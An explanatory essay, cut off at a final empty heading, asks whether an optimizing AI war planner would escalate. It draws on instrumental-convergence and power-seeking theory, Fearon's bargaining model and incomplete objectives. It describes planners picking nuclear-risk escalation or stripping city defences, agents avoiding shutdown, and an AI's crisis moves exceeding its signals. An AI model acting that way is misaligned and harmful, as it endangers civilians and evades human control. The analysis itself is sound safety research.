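# Why an optimizing AI war planner might not escalate, and when it would

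## What is the argument that an optimizing war planner would escalate?

An optimizing planner compares possible plans and picks the one that scores best on its objective, a rule for scoring outcomes. Chess programs and delivery-route software work this way. In war, the plans are sequences of military and diplomatic moves, and the objective expresses a war aim, such as holding a piece of territory. Some writers on AI risk argue that a capable planner would escalate almost whatever its aim, because wider force, more control and a weaker enemy help with nearly anything a state might want from a war. The argument assumes that the planner does its job well and that its objective leaves certain things out, but it doesn't require the planner to be hostile or to malfunction.

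### How a planner scores its options

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates planning with PlaNet, a machine-learning agent from 2018. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, uses one learned model to predict where each sequence would lead and another to estimate how much reward it would collect along the way, then uses the results to refine the sequences. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward model is biased, improving the prediction model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A war planner with excellent intelligence and a careless objective would have the same problem.

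Published objectives for military planners are rare, but Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, give an unusually plain one. Their benchmark, COA-Bench, scores invented courses of action (the military term for candidate plans) by the formula

q = 0.5e − 0.3c − 0.2r

where e stands for effectiveness, c for cost and r for risk. The benchmark is synthetic, and its makers say plainly that it is no operational planner. One of their tests does show what optimizing adds. The simulated enemy either answered with a single random plan or drew eight plans and played the one with the highest q. Against the best of eight, the friendly side's win rate in a stylized wargame fell from 92 to 82 percent. The enemy's objective was the same in both cases, and only the breadth of its search differed.

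The weights matter as much as the choice of factors. If e, c and r each run from 0 to 1, going from no risk to the greatest possible risk lowers a plan's score by 0.2 points, which a rise of 0.4 in effectiveness fully offsets. With no weight on cost or risk, the planner has, in effect, a success-only objective, which scores only the chance of achieving the aim. Researchers do not usually leave out both cost and risk. *IFPV* (2026), which describes a set of language-model agents that draft and check operational plans, reports 19.4 percent more mission success and 41.7 percent lower average operational cost than a language model that plans in a single step.

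Escalation is a step up in the intensity or geographic scope of a conflict, or in the type of weapon used. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives language models five moves in a crisis: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, its use, a threat of nuclear force, and its use. It sorts the moves into three tiers (none, conventional, nuclear) and does not fully rank the moves within a tier. This scale covers weapons but not geography. Raiding a mainland port would also be escalation, even with the same missiles that both sides already fire at sea. The argument concerns only instrumental escalation, in which a planner takes such a step because it helps achieve some other aim, not for its own sake.

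### What AI does in war planning in late 2026

At present AI drafts and compares plans, and people decide. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds. People still select the targets and decide how much risk to accept, according to *The Machine Staff* in War on the Rocks. Speed is the main attraction. In a 2025 US Air Force trial, AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable. Human staff took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. These figures are the Air Force's own (Henley,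 *Human-machine teaming in battle management*), and War on the Rocks reports that the vendor of the best tool had cleaned and arranged the data first.

"Viable" in that trial meant roughly that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force. Officers still judged whether the plan was worthwhile. No one is known to have put the kind of system this argument describes in charge of a war, but the argument bears on today's tools because a commander who chooses among machine-drafted options chooses from those the software ranked near the top. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, distinguish decision-support systems, which make recommendations to humans who make the final decision, from automated self-defence, in which a machine's response could itself start a war. They worry about decision-support systems too, because of automation bias, the human tendency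 to trust and follow computer-generated output. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen and colleagues note, though language models may still shape the assessments those humans receive.

### Instrumental convergence

The worry about war rests on a broader thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces it mainly to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). Bostrom defines a convergent instrumental goal as one where achieving it raises the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The standard example is staying in existence, since a robot can't fetch the coffee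 if it is switched off. Other candidates are resources, information, better reasoning, and keeping one's options open. Many of these are forms of power, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith holds that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition".

Tarsney makes the thesis precise by considering an agent that scores every final outcome between 0 and 1 and always follows the strategy with the highest expected score. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws the scores at random, favouring no outcome in advance and ruling out no pattern of scores. A means is then convergent, roughly, if it is worth pursuing under most such draws.

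A simple example shows why agents tend to prefer having more options. Suppose an agent can either accept one outcome for certain or choose freely between two others. If we don't know how the agent scores the three outcomes, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so two agents in three would take the option that lets them choose. Philosophers dispute how far this carries over to power in the real world, and Tarsney finds only an element of truth in the claim about power. But the intuition is easy to apply to war, since air bases, control of the sea lanes and a beaten opponent keep many options open, whatever the state wants to do next.

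Tarsney's agent has unknown goals, but a war planner has an aim that somebody gave it. The claim about war is therefore more specific: the same few means help with that aim, and would have helped about as much if the aim had been to reopen a strait or free hostages.

### The argument, step by step

1. The planner scores each plan by the chance that it achieves the aim, and picks the plan with the highest score.
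2. More force, control of more land, sea and air, and more time in which to act all raise the chance of achieving the aim.
3. The enemy's ability to resist lowers that chance, so a plan that destroys the ability scores higher than a plan that leaves it intact.
4. Success is almost never certain, so a larger plan almost always has something to add.
5. The best-scoring plan therefore escalates, even when the aim is modest.

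Step 4 extends the argument from large aims to small ones. A planner that only has to defend one island still has reason to attack targets far beyond it, because the defence can fail. The enemy can land again, blockade the harbour, or fire missiles from the mainland. Each possibility is a reason to extend the plan. The missiles come from bases, the bases depend on depots and radars, and the depots answer to a command that will order another attempt next year if it survives. The planner's aim stays the same, but its target list grows because destroying each target makes it slightly more likely to hold the island.

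Steps 2, 3 and 4 are claims about war that can be true in one conflict and false in another, since force can provoke an enemy as well as weaken it. Step 1 is a claim about the planner's design. Whoever writes the objective decides whether it is true, and a planner can be intelligent and militarily competent without it being true.

### The island example

An invented case helps test the argument. A planner must defend an island against an enemy. Its government values the island at 100, in arbitrary units, and would count a nuclear war as a loss of 5,000 in the same units. The planner has four options, each with a chance of success, a loss from the fighting itself (or, for negotiation, a small loss from the talks), and a chance of setting off a nuclear war.

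| Option | Chance of success | War cost | Chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | 0.60 | 2 | 0 |
| Defend locally | 0.80 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Strike mainland bases | 0.90 | 25 | 0.02 |
| Attack to disarm the enemy across the theatre | 0.95 | 60 | 0.15 |

The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real conflict, and another author could defend quite different ones. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument hold by assumption, because every larger option has a higher chance of success than the one above it.

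Give this table to a planner with a success-only objective. It scores 1 for every outcome in which the island is held and 0 for every outcome in which it is lost, so with a chance of success p the expected score of an option is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The four scores are the figures in the first column of numbers, so the planner picks the attack across the theatre. Multiplying each score by 100, the value of the island, doesn't change the ranking. Compared with strikes on the mainland bases, the wider attack raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points and the chance of nuclear war by 13, but the score includes only the chance of success. Holding the island counts as 1, whether it is held by treaty or after a nuclear exchange.

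The planner would also switch options for a very small gain. If a staff officer added a fifth option with a 0.951 chance of success and an even chance of nuclear war, the planner would choose it because its chance of success is 0.001 higher. People who find the argument alarming tend to have this sort of behaviour in mind. Their critics mostly reply that no sane defence ministry would write such an objective. The alarmed side answers that a ministry might do so without noticing, by specifying its aim carefully and leaving out everything it takes for granted.

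### Where the replies strike

Seven replies meet the argument, and each attacks a particular step.

- A means can be useful without being the best one available, which attacks the inference to step 5 from the usefulness of force and control in steps 2 and 3.
- Escalation is costly, and an objective that counts the costs may rank a smaller plan first; this denies step 1's assumption that the planner scores the aim alone.
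- With a limited aim, one that can be fully achieved, further success adds nothing, so the larger plan may lack the extra value that step 4 gives it.
- A planner that satisfices, accepting any plan that passes a set standard, has no need of the highest score that step 1 tells it to find.
- If outcomes stop counting after a fixed horizon, control that pays off later is worth nothing to the planner, which weakens step 2.
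- Uncertainty about what an attack would set off, or about what the commanders really value, may favour plans that leave room to turn back, against the confidence in force that steps 2 and 3 take for granted.
- Deterrence attacks step 3, since an enemy who can still retaliate may make an attack on its forces cost more than it gains.

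## Does it follow that a useful means will be used?

The escalation argument infers from the usefulness of force that an AI war planner will use it. People don't reason this way about money. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) is sure that money would help with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare, and he won't sacrifice them even for a large gain.

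### Three claims in one thesis

Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence, then adds a third, stronger claim that he thinks the argument for an AI catastrophe needs.

- Goal Realization: some means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
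- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization considers one goal at a time. Goal Pursuit is harder to establish because it concerns agents, who usually have several goals and must choose among alternatives. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. He complains that the common phrase "will be incentivised" can mean either that an agent would benefit from having something or that it would be rational for the agent to try to get it.

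Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even harder to establish, because it adds a claim about how far an agent will go. Most people want to be paid, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail and partly because most find world domination unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use states as a comparison. A state that seeks power need not obliterate its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

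The same three claims can be made about war. The weakest is that attacking the enemy's mainland would help with many war aims. A stronger one is that planners with many different aims would order the attack, and the strongest is that they would keep escalating as far as a general war between nuclear powers. An analyst who shows that strikes on mainland bases would help to hold an island has established only the weakest claim.

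If the planner's only objective is success, however, usefulness comes much closer to implying use. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about things other than money, but this planner's objective includes only the island. Thorstad uses the term "catastrophic underweighting" for agents that assign far too little disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment. The success-only planner is an extreme case of the same fault, since it assigns no disvalue to nuclear war.

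Even then, a useful means may go unused because there is a better use for the same resources. If we set aside the theatre-wide attack, the aircraft needed for the mainland strikes might instead be able to stay over the island and raise the chance of holding it from 0.80 to 0.92. The strikes would still be useful, since they would raise the chance to 0.90, but the success-only planner would keep the aircraft over the island. Diverting them would lower the chance of success from 0.92 to 0.90, so the planner would take that loss into account even without a separate penalty in its objective. The best use of the aircraft may not be the restrained one, however.

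Some people reply that a very capable agent could acquire resources and technology easily, so it would pursue them more readily than people do. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly right for a war planner. Whether a planner minds a nuclear war depends on its objective, not its skill. But a more skilled planner loses fewer aircraft in a raid, and any planner that needs those aircraft for its aim will want to keep them. A better planner may therefore find more raids worth flying.

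### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to support something like Goal Pursuit with mathematics. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves among a finite set of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate determines how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

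Their measure of a state's power is, roughly, the best average reward the agent could get from that state onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A shutdown state allows only one future, so its power is 1/2. If the agent can instead settle in either of two states, it picks the one with the higher reward, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3.

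The central proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose that an agent can go left or right, and that the right-hand branch contains a copy of everything on the left, plus something extra. If a reward function makes going left optimal, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes going right optimal. So at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour right as favour left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Since many models represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, they conclude that agents that maximize average reward will tend to avoid it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthened one toy result from at least half of the rearrangements to at least three quarters.

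These proofs assume an agent that acts optimally in a finite world and can see exactly which state it is in. Turner and colleagues warn that many real tasks are only partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They conjecture, without proving it, that optimal agents who care enough about the future will accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower other agents, which a theory of war would need to explain.

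Even in the model, moving to the more powerful position is not always optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to one with power 2/3. With random rewards, the move to greater power is optimal only a third of the time, because for most reward functions it is a detour. A general who sets out to destroy an enemy's entire air force before relieving one garrison may be taking a similar detour.

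Thorstad objects to the swapping itself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have ended up with those values. Counting the possible rearrangements doesn't show how likely each one is, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others.

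He also shows how much the result depends on the list of states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. The same is true of a model of war. Suppose that a modeller lists 4 ways a war could end by force and 40 possible treaties, and that the planner can bring about any of them. If the scores are random and independent, the best outcome will be a treaty 40 times out of 44, or about 91 percent of the time. If the modeller instead describes the same war with 40 military endings and 4 treaties, the best outcome will be a military one about 91 percent of the time.

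### Random goals produce at most a bias

Gallow also starts from ignorance of an agent's goals, but he reaches a weaker conclusion than Bostrom. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random. He assumes that no outcome is expected to please Sia more than another, that strong likes are as probable as equally strong dislikes, and that Sia's attitude to each outcome is independent of its attitude to the others. In a one-off choice between two options with different expected consequences, such as bombing a port or leaving it alone, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

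With three or more options, some choices become more likely than others. Gallow calls this a bias, meaning only that Sia chooses an option with a probability above 1/n, where n is the number of options. He finds biases towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping Sia's present desires, and towards options that allow more choices later, but none towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

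The preference for leaving less to chance comes from averaging. If an option could lead to many outcomes, its expected score is an average of many random numbers, which tends to fall near the middle. If an option leads to one certain outcome, its score is a single random number, which is more often extremely high or extremely low. When the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the spread of an option's expected score is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for four equally likely outcomes. If Sia has one option with a certain outcome and two that each lead to four equally likely outcomes, with no outcome shared between options, it will choose the certain one about 40 percent of the time and each of the others about 30 percent.

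If a wide attack sets off reactions that nobody can foresee, this bias mildly disfavours escalation. Captured air bases might allow more choices later, which would favour it. Of one decision in which the biases he describes conflicted, Gallow said he had no idea which would outweigh the other. None of this justifies predicting that a planner with unknown goals will escalate. But Gallow proves that with four options, as in the island example, Sia would choose any given one at least 12.5 percent of the time, and few governments would accept that chance of a theatre-wide attack.

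### When one position really is more powerful

Tarsney asks which positions an agent with random goals would prefer, without assuming that its scores for different outcomes are independent. He represents a situation as a decision tree, with points where the agent chooses, points where the next step is random, and outcomes at the ends of the branches. Each strategy for the whole tree gives the agent a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Each position in the tree therefore offers a set of lotteries.

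On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Survival roughly fits the simple definition, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same lottery it would get by dying. Tarsney also defines looser kinds of power, which compare sets of lotteries after relabelling the outcomes.

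But most real choices involve trade-offs, where each option closes off possibilities that the other leaves open. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions can reliably predict which ones agents with unknown goals will prefer. Four outcomes, labelled to fit the island case, illustrate his proof. A war can end with the island held, divided or lost, or with a nuclear war. Diplomacy lets the government rule out any one of these, leaving the other three equally likely. A military build-up lets it raise any one of them to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

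| Government | Expected score with diplomacy | Expected score with build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Scores nuclear war 0 and everything else 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Scores holding the whole island 1 and everything else 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A government that fears only a nuclear war prefers diplomacy, while one that wants only the whole island prefers the build-up. An outsider who didn't know a government's goal couldn't predict its choice by comparing how much power each option offers.

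Escalation usually involves trade-offs of this kind. Strikes on mainland bases may win control of the air, but they use up aircraft and missiles, and allies who agreed to defend the island may refuse to join a wider war. The strikes may also end the enemy's restraint, such as its decision so far not to bomb the government's cities. After them, the government can no longer seek a settlement with both mainlands untouched. It has gained control but lost some options, so its new position isn't more powerful than its old one on the simple definition, and any reason to escalate has to come from its particular aim.

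A disarming strike that would work is the exception. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes its expected score would never prefer another position, and would find nearly absolute power almost as attractive. A government that had disarmed its enemy across the theatre could choose to occupy territory, dictate terms or restore the old border, and the aircraft and allies it had lost would matter much less.

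A planner might take large risks for such a position. Suppose that local defence has an 80 percent chance of holding the island, that a successful disarming strike guarantees holding it, and that a failed strike loses it. A success-only planner will strike whenever the chance of failure is below 20 percent. If local defence already works 99 percent of the time, it will strike only when that chance is below 1 percent. Tarsney argues that agents have less reason to seek absolute power when their prospects without it are already very good, or when seeking it requires large sacrifices. In a world like the present one, where even the most powerful cannot hope for anything like absolute power, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do. A planner that can't find its enemy's submarines is still in such a world.

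### A war planner's goal is not random

The random-goal results have limited force here because a war planner's designers know its aim. Gallow says that anyone who objects to his argument should object to how he spreads probability over possible desires. A war planner's aim is also adversarial, because the government wants to hold the island and the enemy wants to take it.

Tarsney points out that power need not be a contest. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggest, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one can get what it wants only if the others lack the power to prevent it. Wars are mostly conflicts of this kind. Sia has no more reason to want the enemy's landing craft destroyed than to want them intact, but the island planner has reason to want them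 destroyed. Given the island numbers, a success-only planner will choose the mainland strikes over local defence every time, however likely or unlikely an agent with random goals would be to choose them.

Designers can also encourage restraint through the goals they set. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking. Thorstad is more optimistic, at least about language models. He discusses computer scientist Stuart Russell's scenario in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer quickly gives tumours to every living person so that it can run trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that goals are most likely to go badly wrong when designers have to reduce them to simple formulas,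 and that we can't assume future systems will need that.

A military planning program that ranks plans by a formula, as COA-Bench does, has the kind of objective that worries him. A language model given a commander's order might supply the limits that the commander assumed but didn't state. But one refusal in a chat is weak evidence that it would do so while comparing thousands of plans. Even a model that rates nuclear war as a disaster may be only one part of a planner, and the software around it may still rank its proposals only by their chance of success.

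## Is escalation too costly for any sensible objective?

Wider wars kill more people, destroy more aircraft and use more money, and some could end in nuclear war. A planner that counts these losses will often prefer a smaller plan, since a slightly better chance of success rarely justifies a much larger war. This argument fails when the aim is valuable enough. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, makes a stronger argument that does not depend on the aim being modest. If fighting uses up or destroys anything either side values, some settlement would leave both sides better off than fighting would.

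### The bargaining range

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory, and let x be the share that A ends up with. In the simplest case each state values its share in proportion to its size. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. The fighting costs them a and b, measured as fractions of what the territory is worth to them. War is then worth

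p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a = p − a

to A, and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers a settlement if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which means that x is less than p + b. Both states therefore prefer every split between p − a and p + b to war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the total cost of the war.

With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 on each side, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If the two sides agree on 0.6, A gets 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would get on average from war, and B gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. A planner that compared war with getting nothing would choose war, because 0.5 is more than 0. Fearon criticizes older explanations of war for stopping at this comparison without explaining why the two sides didn't settle.

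Fearon's proof needs three assumptions. First, there is one true probability that A would win, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Second, each government likes a guaranteed half of the territory at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the two sides can divide the territory at any point. Fearon finds none of these especially demanding, although he names Hitler as a possible exception to the second.

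The derivation also applies if the two sides are already fighting when they bargain. If they are fighting over an island and one of them is considering a wider war, p, a and b can describe that wider war, and there will again be terms that both sides prefer to it.

Even a planner that ignored its own side's costs would find such terms if it gave partial credit for part of the territory. With a = 0, the range in the example still runs from 0.6 to 0.7, because B's costs make B willing to concede something. But the success-only planner in the island example scores a divided island as 0, the same as a lost one, so it would never prefer a division to fighting.

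### How the two sides miss the settlement

Fearon explains wars between rational states in three ways: private information that states have reasons to misrepresent, promises that the other side can't rely on, and stakes that can't be divided.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 illustrates how private information can prevent a settlement. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but it couldn't use this to get a better offer. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and revealing the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat the attack. A state often gains by looking stronger or more determined than it is, so its rivals discount what it says.

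Counting costs does not prevent this kind of war. Suppose that A can make one demand, which B must either accept or fight over. As before, p is 0.6 and A's cost is 0.1, but A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.35. B will accept a demand of 0.7 in either case. It will accept a demand of 0.95 only if its cost is 0.35, and otherwise it will fight, which leaves A with 0.5. The larger demand is worth

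0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725

to A, which is more than 0.7. A planner with all of A's costs in its score would therefore accept an even chance of war. The figures are invented, but Fearon proves that, under broad conditions, a state that is unsure of its opponent's costs and not too worried about its own will make a demand that carries some risk of war.

Unreliable promises can cause a war even when nobody is hiding anything. Fearon compares two states that gain by attacking first to a pair of gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did, and that war still costs each side 0.1. A will hold back only if its share is above 0.65, and B only if A's share is below 0.55, so no division satisfies both.

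A shift in power has a similar effect. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyses states that divide a territory's benefits every year. To illustrate his model, suppose that a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the benefits, and that a rising state's chance of winning will go from 0.4 this year to 0.7 next year. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original benefits a year. If it waits, the rising state can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year from a later war and will not settle for less, which leaves the declining state at most 0.44. The rising state would promise 0.5 a year forever to avoid being attacked while it is weak, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong. A declining state that cares enough about later years will therefore attack, even if the rising state offers it everything in the first year.

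Powell finds that, in general, bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the amount peace would save. In this example, the shift is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 a year, while war destroys 0.2. He shows that the gunslingers have the same problem, since a state that chooses to talk gives its enemy the chance to strike first. Following Powell, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) call the two cases strategically equivalent. Powell also applies the condition to strategic ground. A government might give up a mountain pass, or an island with an airfield, if it could be sure that the enemy wouldn't use it to demand more.

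Fearon thinks that indivisible stakes are the least convincing explanation for war. Governments can usually add money or other issues to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France. Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If A would win a war with probability 0.6, the two states could draw lots for the territory at those odds and avoid the losses from fighting, but the loser might refuse to hand it over. A success-only planner would be indifferent between this lottery and the war, because both give it a 0.6 chance of the whole territory. But B would accept a lottery that gave A a chance of up to 0.7, and the planner would also prefer the lottery to war if its chance were above 0.6.

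A state can meet these conditions without going to war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that any sufficient explanation has to treat the outbreak of war as partly a matter of chance.

### Would a better-informed planner settle?

In the example with two possible costs for B, a planner that knew which one was correct would demand either 0.7 or 0.95 and never fight. Its average payoff would be 0.825 instead of 0.725. So better intelligence can prevent some wars that come from private information, and a machine that reads satellite images and intercepted messages quickly might provide that intelligence.

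The enemy will still try to hide things, and may have AI planners of its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects that, as AI agents become more capable, strategic reasons for secrecy will limit what they share more than difficulty communicating. AI planners also don't reliably do what they signal. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude's moves matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but went beyond them 60 percent of the time at the highest levels.

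If only one side becomes better informed, that side can also end up worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which a defender faces one of two equally likely situations and can either guess which it is or decline to guess. A wrong guess is disastrous, so an uninformed defender declines. The attacker then makes its best move against a cautious defender, and the defender gets a payoff of 3. If an AI system privately shows the defender the true situation, and the attacker knows this, the defender will guess correctly, the attacker will change its move, and the defender will get only 2. The defender would be better off if it could commit to staying uninformed, but the AI system has a strong incentive to share what it has learned.

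Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study a different kind of knowledge, each side's knowledge of how much it would gain by winning. In their model, two parties escalate until one concedes or a disaster strikes at a level neither can predict. Peace becomes more likely if both parties learn more about their own stakes while the average stakes stay the same. A party that discovers it has little to gain concedes earlier, and this outweighs the extra persistence of a party that discovers it has a lot to gain, because one concession ends the crisis. A small improvement in only one side's knowledge helps about half as much if the parties start out alike, but it can make peace less likely if they start out unequal. Raising the stakes themselves also makes peace less likely. These results cover only what each side knows about itself, so they don't show what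 would happen if a planner learned more about its enemy.

Better information does not by itself solve commitment problems. In Powell's examples, states fight even though both know everything relevant. He also notes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. An excellent planner might recommend an attack because it saw a closing window of opportunity that a human staff would have missed. The planner could even create the window, since a state may fear the power that advanced AI would give its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's and Powell's models to that fear and examines how the leading state could signal that it would not use a decisive advantage against its rival's sovereignty.

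### Scoring the island with every cost counted

With every cost in the objective, the score of an option in the island example becomes

(chance of success × value of the island) − war cost − (chance of nuclear war × 5,000).

With the island valued at 100, defending locally scores 80 − 10 − 5 = 65. The table gives the scores at two values of the island, both with all costs counted and with the nuclear term left out.

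| Option | All costs, island worth 100 | No nuclear term, island worth 100 | No nuclear term, island worth 500 | All costs, island worth 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | 58 | 58 | 298 | 298 |
| Defend locally | 65 | 70 | 390 | 385 |
| Strike mainland bases | −35 | 65 | 425 | 325 |
| Attack to disarm the enemy across the theatre | −715 | 35 | 415 | −335 |

When the objective counts everything and the island is worth 100, the planner defends locally. The theatre-wide attack that the success-only planner chose ranks last by a wide margin.

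Leaving out the nuclear term doesn't change the choice when the island is worth 100, though it cuts the lead of local defence over the mainland strikes from 100 points to 5. Officers who tested the planner only in minor disputes might conclude that the missing term didn't matter. At a value of 500, the planner switches to the mainland strikes, by 425 to 390. Restoring the term moves it back to local defence, by 385 to 325. A government might well raise the value it puts on an island in the middle of a crisis, for instance by declaring it a vital interest. (A high enough value would outweigh even the full costs.)

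The reason is in Fearon's model, where a and b are costs relative to the stakes. A war cost of 10 is a tenth of the value of an island worth 100, but only a fiftieth of one worth 500. As the stakes rise, the costs included in the score become smaller relative to them, and the planner relies more heavily on the cost left out.

The table also leaves out a settlement that divides the island's value, which Fearon's argument implies could be better for both sides than fighting. With all costs counted, local defence is worth 0.65 of the island's value to the government. Suppose that the enemy has a 0.2 chance of taking the island and its war cost would be 0.1, so fighting is worth 0.1 to it. Both sides would then do better with any settlement that gave the government between 65 and 90 percent of the island's value. The planner fights because its only diplomatic option is talks with a 0.60 chance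 of keeping the island, and counting every cost in its objective doesn't add a settlement to its options.

### Why a missing cost tends to grow

A planner whose objective leaves out some kind of harm often has a reason to cause it, as *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so having more of one attribute eventually means having less of another. The first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

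Air defence shows how this could happen in a war. Suppose a government has 100 interceptor missiles, with 40 protecting the island and 60 protecting its cities. It tells the planner to maximize the chance of holding the island and doesn't mention the cities, because nobody imagines that it would need to. Moving ten interceptors to the island helps a little, and moving ten more helps a little less. As long as each one still adds something, the planner will keep moving them until the cities have none, because its objective gives no value to defending the cities. It would treat anything else the objective leaves out the same way, if using it improved the chance of holding the island.

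Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need roughly two further conditions to show that the result must be bad. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Under those conditions, optimizing any incomplete objective for long enough leaves the person worse off than any level they name. Cities under missile attack and the risk of nuclear war seem to meet the second condition. The planner's own aircraft are an exception, since it needs them to hold the island.

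They also offer two remedies. If the machine can keep every attribute the objective omits exactly as it was, gains on the objective are real gains. People can also revise the objective at regular intervals, provided the machine doesn't waste resources or interfere with the revisions, and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Both remedies are hard to apply to a war, because the enemy changes things the planner was supposed to leave alone, and armed forces want these tools largely because they are fast.

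Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, doubt that writing a more complete objective can work for a very capable system judged only on outcomes. They give conditions under which almost any fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe, because a safe one would need an impractically large amount of information about what its designers care about. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is harmless, and a system with the right amount of capability is both safe and useful. Their agent knows exactly how the world works and can pick any available strategy. A staff tool that ranks four plans written by officers is much closer to the safe case, and adding the nuclear term to its objective fixes it. The result bears more on a planner that invents its own plans, which may find a way to cause harm that its designers never thought of.

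### Whose costs are in the score

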